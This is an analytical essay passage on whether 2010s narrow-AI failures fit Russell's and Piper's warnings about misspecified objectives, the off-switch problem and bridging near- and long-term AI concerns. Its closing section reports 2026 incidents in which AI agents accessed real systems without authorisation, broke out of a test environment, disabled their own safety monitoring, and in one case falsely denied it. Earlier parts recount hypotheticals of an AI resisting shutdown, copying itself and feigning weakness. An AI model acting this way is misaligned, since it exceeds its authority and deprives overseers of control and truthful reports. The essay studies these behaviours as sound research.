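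Stuart Russell, who founded the center where Campbell worked, developed the argument most fully. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), he used the term "standard model" for machines that pursue a fixed objective chosen by people. He thought people could never specify such an objective completely. His example of existing damage was social-media software that learned to get more clicks "by manipulating human preferences". In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, reprinted on the website Philosophies of Life, he added that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. A badly chosen objective can therefore do more damage as more people use a system, even if the system gets no smarter.

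Russell also expected a superintelligent machine to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. No narrow system of the decade had done this. His proposed remedy was to leave the machine unsure of what people want. Quanta Magazine (2020) explained the idea with a game in which a robot can book a hotel room for a woman named Harriet, do nothing, or ask her first, which gives her the chance to stop it. The room might be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0.

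If every value in that range is equally likely, Harriet will accept 60% of the time, and the rooms she accepts will be worth +30 on average:

value of asking = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18

The robot therefore does better by asking than by booking the room at once, which is worth only +10. If it were certain that Harriet would accept, asking would gain nothing, and it would have no reason to leave her in charge. Russell and his collaborators proved that a robot of this kind will let the person decide unless it is completely certain what that person would do. The example assumes that Harriet knows what is good for her. Russell worried that people behave too irrationally for a machine to work out their real preferences easily.

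### How well the failures of the 2010s fit

The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited fits the argument well because it was good at predicting spending, which was the wrong thing to predict. Predicting spending more accurately would also have widened the racial gap, up to a point. A program that scored patients at random would be useless but would treat equally sick Black and white patients alike, while a perfect predictor of spending would reproduce the whole $1,801 difference between them.

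It could not go beyond that difference, however, because the program only ranked patients and took no actions that might have changed their spending. The catastrophe Russell feared has no such limit, because it involves a machine that acts on the world to raise its score. The hospital program was also easy to correct. When its manufacturer tried a different target, most of the bias disappeared, and nothing in the software resisted the change.

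Recommendation feeds reach many more people, but the evidence that they cause harm is weaker. Quanta Magazine called YouTube's feed the "most alarming example" of AI whose goals differ from people's, but later studies of what people actually watched found little evidence that it routinely radicalised ordinary viewers.

Russell's explanation was also more specific than the evidence supported. A program trained to pick each post for its chance of an immediate click is not rewarded for changing the reader's tastes. Only a program trained to maximise clicks over weeks or months would be, and Russell's article does not establish that the companies trained theirs this way. A feed could still change people's tastes as a side effect, but that would be a different fault from learning to manipulate them.

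Feeds are also a difficult example because, if viewers lose while the company gains, the system may be doing just what its owner wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley researcher, told Quanta Magazine that many engineers had made mistakes about the incentives they gave their systems. But YouTube built its feed to keep people watching for longer because it earned money from advertising. Piper wrote of a disconnect between what "we" tell our systems to do and what "we" want, but using "we" for both obscures the conflict of interest between the company and its viewers.

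The Uber crash fits less well, because the software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian and a more capable program would probably have braked in time. In an interview published by Aventine, Russell suggested that some self-driving accidents may have happened because a vision system completely failed to detect an obstacle, and he thought people were reading too much into such systems' successes. That worry is about incompetence, and it is closer to Pedro Domingos's complaint about stupid computers than to Russell's own warning about superintelligence.

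Uber's engineers delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms, which does look like a badly balanced objective. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher, told Quanta Magazine that extremely safe self-driving cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. She had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. People therefore want more from a car than collision avoidance. But Uber's engineers knowingly made this trade-off themselves, whereas nobody had thought of the simulated creatures' solution.

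Piper's example of reoffending scores only partly fits the argument. Arrests are a poor proxy for crime, as the argument requires, but the trade-off Chouldechova proved would remain even with perfect records of crime. A better-chosen objective therefore could not satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute.

Australia's Robodebt scheme hardly fits the comparison, because its software maximised nothing and did the arithmetic that officials intended. Someone could make the comparison work by saying that the government pursued a bad measure, since it sought savings at the expense of people who owed nothing. The Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) discusses a similar comparison between superintelligent AI and capitalism, in which each relentlessly pursues a single goal. The blogger agreed that corporations and future AI would be alike in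 some ways, but warned against taking the likeness too far.

Lawsuits and a royal commission established what officials had done wrong in Robodebt, and better methods of training machines would have made no difference. The same is largely true of Michigan's false fraud findings.

The argument describes one important kind of failure, not narrow AI in general. Google's mislabelled photographs and Watson's dangerous cancer advice, like the Uber crash, are mistakes that better systems should make less often. Piper and Russell chose cases that illustrated their point and did not claim to have sampled failures fairly, so the number of good examples in their articles does not show how common the kind of failure the argument describes was.

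### Other links between present and future

Present-day harms and speculative dangers can be connected even if they do not share a mechanism. Baum (2016) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions would help with both. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division between the two camps a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and research, because these could shape what happens later, and that people working on current problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

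A law written for hospital software could also help regulators oversee later systems. If it gave them access to a program's inputs and outcomes, and money to hire people who could analyse that data, the same staff and powers would be available when hospitals bought something far more capable. This would help even if the two systems failed in different ways. But the law could also be useless for a new kind of system, so the benefit for later systems has to be shown for each policy.

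Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and wanted researchers to stop relying on the two labels. Four familiar worries might sit roughly like this on the four scales they proposed instead:

| Worry | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased bail score | Current | Immediate | Fairly high | Severe for some defendants |
| Scoring systems that entrench inequality | Current | Generations | Low | Large |
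| Mass unemployment | More advanced | Years or decades | Moderate | Large |
| Loss of control to superintelligence | Far more advanced | Unknown date, permanent | Low | Extreme |

The second row shows the scheme's benefit most clearly, because the old labels don't cover it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives a similar example, in which algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies combine, without AGI, to lock in much more extreme global inequality.

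Prunkl and Whittlestone also used the scales to explain why the camps misunderstood each other. The capabilities and impacts scales concern time, while the certainty and extremity scales are closer to people's reasons for choosing a subject. Their example was Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom, which they thought was less about when superintelligence would arrive than about whether work on it was already important and feasible.

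Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed a more direct connection. An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use could play this part in several ways:

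- Competition between countries over AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers and encourage developers to neglect safety.
- Feeds that spread false information could weaken the public's response to a pandemic or to climate change.
- Surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

The size of such an effect depends on every step. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 this century of a pandemic that would destroy civilisation if the world responded badly. If false information raised the chance of a bad response from 50% to 55%, the added risk would be

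1/1,000 × 0.05 = 1/20,000

That is small, but far above the one in ten million that Huw Price suggested as a crude limit. But the result is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered their pathways as a hypothesis and did not estimate how likely each one was.

They also deliberately said little about AI's benefits, such as its possible use in responding to disasters, so their paper cannot show whether AI raises existential risk overall. Some of the evidence they cited about feeds and self-radicalisation concerns effects that are still disputed. Their pathways involve power and information, so they don't obviously cover a bail score with unequal error rates. The pathways give people worried about extinction a reason to care about surveillance and propaganda, but not necessarily about everything that critics of narrow AI wanted fixed.

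### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) asked whether the failures of existing systems were small-scale demonstrations of future difficulties or whether such extrapolation was unwarranted. They did not try to answer the question, but argued that the two camps could work together on policy anyway.

Their model was the "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. It suits problems that need urgent action when the underlying dispute won't be resolved soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. For AI, they suggested rules on military uses, disinformation, opaque surveillance and the publication of research that others could misuse. One person might support limits on surveillance to protect privacy today,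 and another to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas supported their advice with three historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, and a community of scientists opposed to missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases are suggestive but weak evidence that unity was decisive. American and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to sign the treaty, and three cases cannot show how often united experts fail.

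They also named several weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement of this kind may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has settled what it was for. Suppose both camps support a law that requires outsiders to test AI systems before release. Once it passes, the regulator can afford only ten tests a year. One camp wants to use them on hiring and benefits software, and the other on the most capable general models. Their agreement that testing should be required doesn't settle which systems to test.

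An agreement can also be too vague to matter. If everyone endorses "responsible AI" but nobody specifies a test or a penalty, the two camps lose the chance to argue about their differences and get no policy in return. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements tied to concrete measures. They also acknowledged that acting too early could cut off a discussion that might have led to better policy.

### Differences that a common cause would not remove

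People could accept Piper's argument entirely and still disagree about what to do first. Two donors might agree that the hospital program and a future superintelligence would fail because someone chose the wrong measure. One might fund audits of hospital software because patients are missing out on care now, while the other funds research on how to train more capable systems. Piper's argument implies that the two faults are related, but it doesn't settle whether present patients or future generations have the stronger claim on the donors' money.

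Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote that better evidence could narrow empirical disagreements, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can do useful work on its dangers in advance. They did not think it could settle disagreements about values, such as whether people have a special duty to those alive today or to the worst off.

Krakovna, whose list of failures Piper had used, reached a similar conclusion in an article for the Future of Life Institute (2018). She saw little competition between the two kinds of work for money or researchers, partly because they attracted people with different motives. Someone who mainly cared about social justice would be more likely to study algorithmic bias, and someone who mainly cared about the long-term future, superintelligence. She thought the two might compete for media attention, but said the press could in theory resolve this by giving nearly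 all its airtime to current concerns.

In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published four years after her first article, Piper (2022) described researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, as still deeply divided. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, accepted much of the case for continuity without changing its priorities. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) took long-term risks seriously but objected to the "outsized attention" given to AGI and superintelligence when highly capable models already needed urgent regulation.

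Crawford and Calo also differed from Russell in asking whether a system should be built at all. They wanted the people it would affect to have some say before anyone assumed it would exist, while Russell wanted designers to replace fixed objectives with better ones. A Chicago resident who objects to predictive policing may want the city not to use it at all, rather than to use a system that understands her preferences more accurately.

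### AI agents in 2026

By 2026 there was evidence from much more capable systems. Companies were using AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Some of these agents behaved in ways similar to what people had warned about in the late 2010s.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. By September, when Anthropic published a fuller assessment, it had found a fourth incident. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected.

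Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after further study it also blamed the models' behaviour. It found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it had also engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate.

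These incidents fit the continuity argument better than most failures of the 2010s. The models had a narrow task, the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and only a capable model could have done the damage. The incidents support Piper and Russell's shared prediction that more capable systems would sometimes cause harm by pursuing an assigned task in ways their designers did not intend.

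Present failures bear on an argument between Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answered in 2019 that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well but would not treat them as its concern if its objective left them out.

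The evidence from 2026 supports neither man completely. One Claude model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model usually continued even when the researchers made the danger of real harm plainer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A machine with the kind of fixed objective Russell described would have had no reason to stop. These models did respond to limits outside the task, but not reliably enough to prevent the harm.

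Russell's prediction about off switches has had a less direct test. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it. Russell had expected machines to interfere with human control because that control threatened their objectives. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether the agents acted for that reason or followed instructions too zealously. One agent switched off the alerts after being told not to send messages on a workplace chat service, which makes excessive obedience plausible. The other agent's false denial is harder to explain that way.

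Weakening a monitor also falls short of preventing a shutdown. Piper had warned in 2018 that an advanced AI with internet access might hack other computers and copy itself onto them to avoid being turned off. The Claude models did break into other computers, but they did so to complete a hacking exercise, not to survive. Piper had also suggested that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it was until people gave it more resources. The four Claude incidents did not test that prediction, nor did they test whether a machine would accumulate power for its own purposes or whether reckless behaviour could lead to human extinction.

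The incidents also do not show that anyone could have foreseen them by studying narrow AI. An engineer who knew the hospital study would have known to check whether a system had the right target. She would have had less reason to expect a model to reason its way into dismissing evidence that its surroundings were real, because the hospital program did not reason about its surroundings. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in its own models, but its tests before release did not show that they could be this severe.
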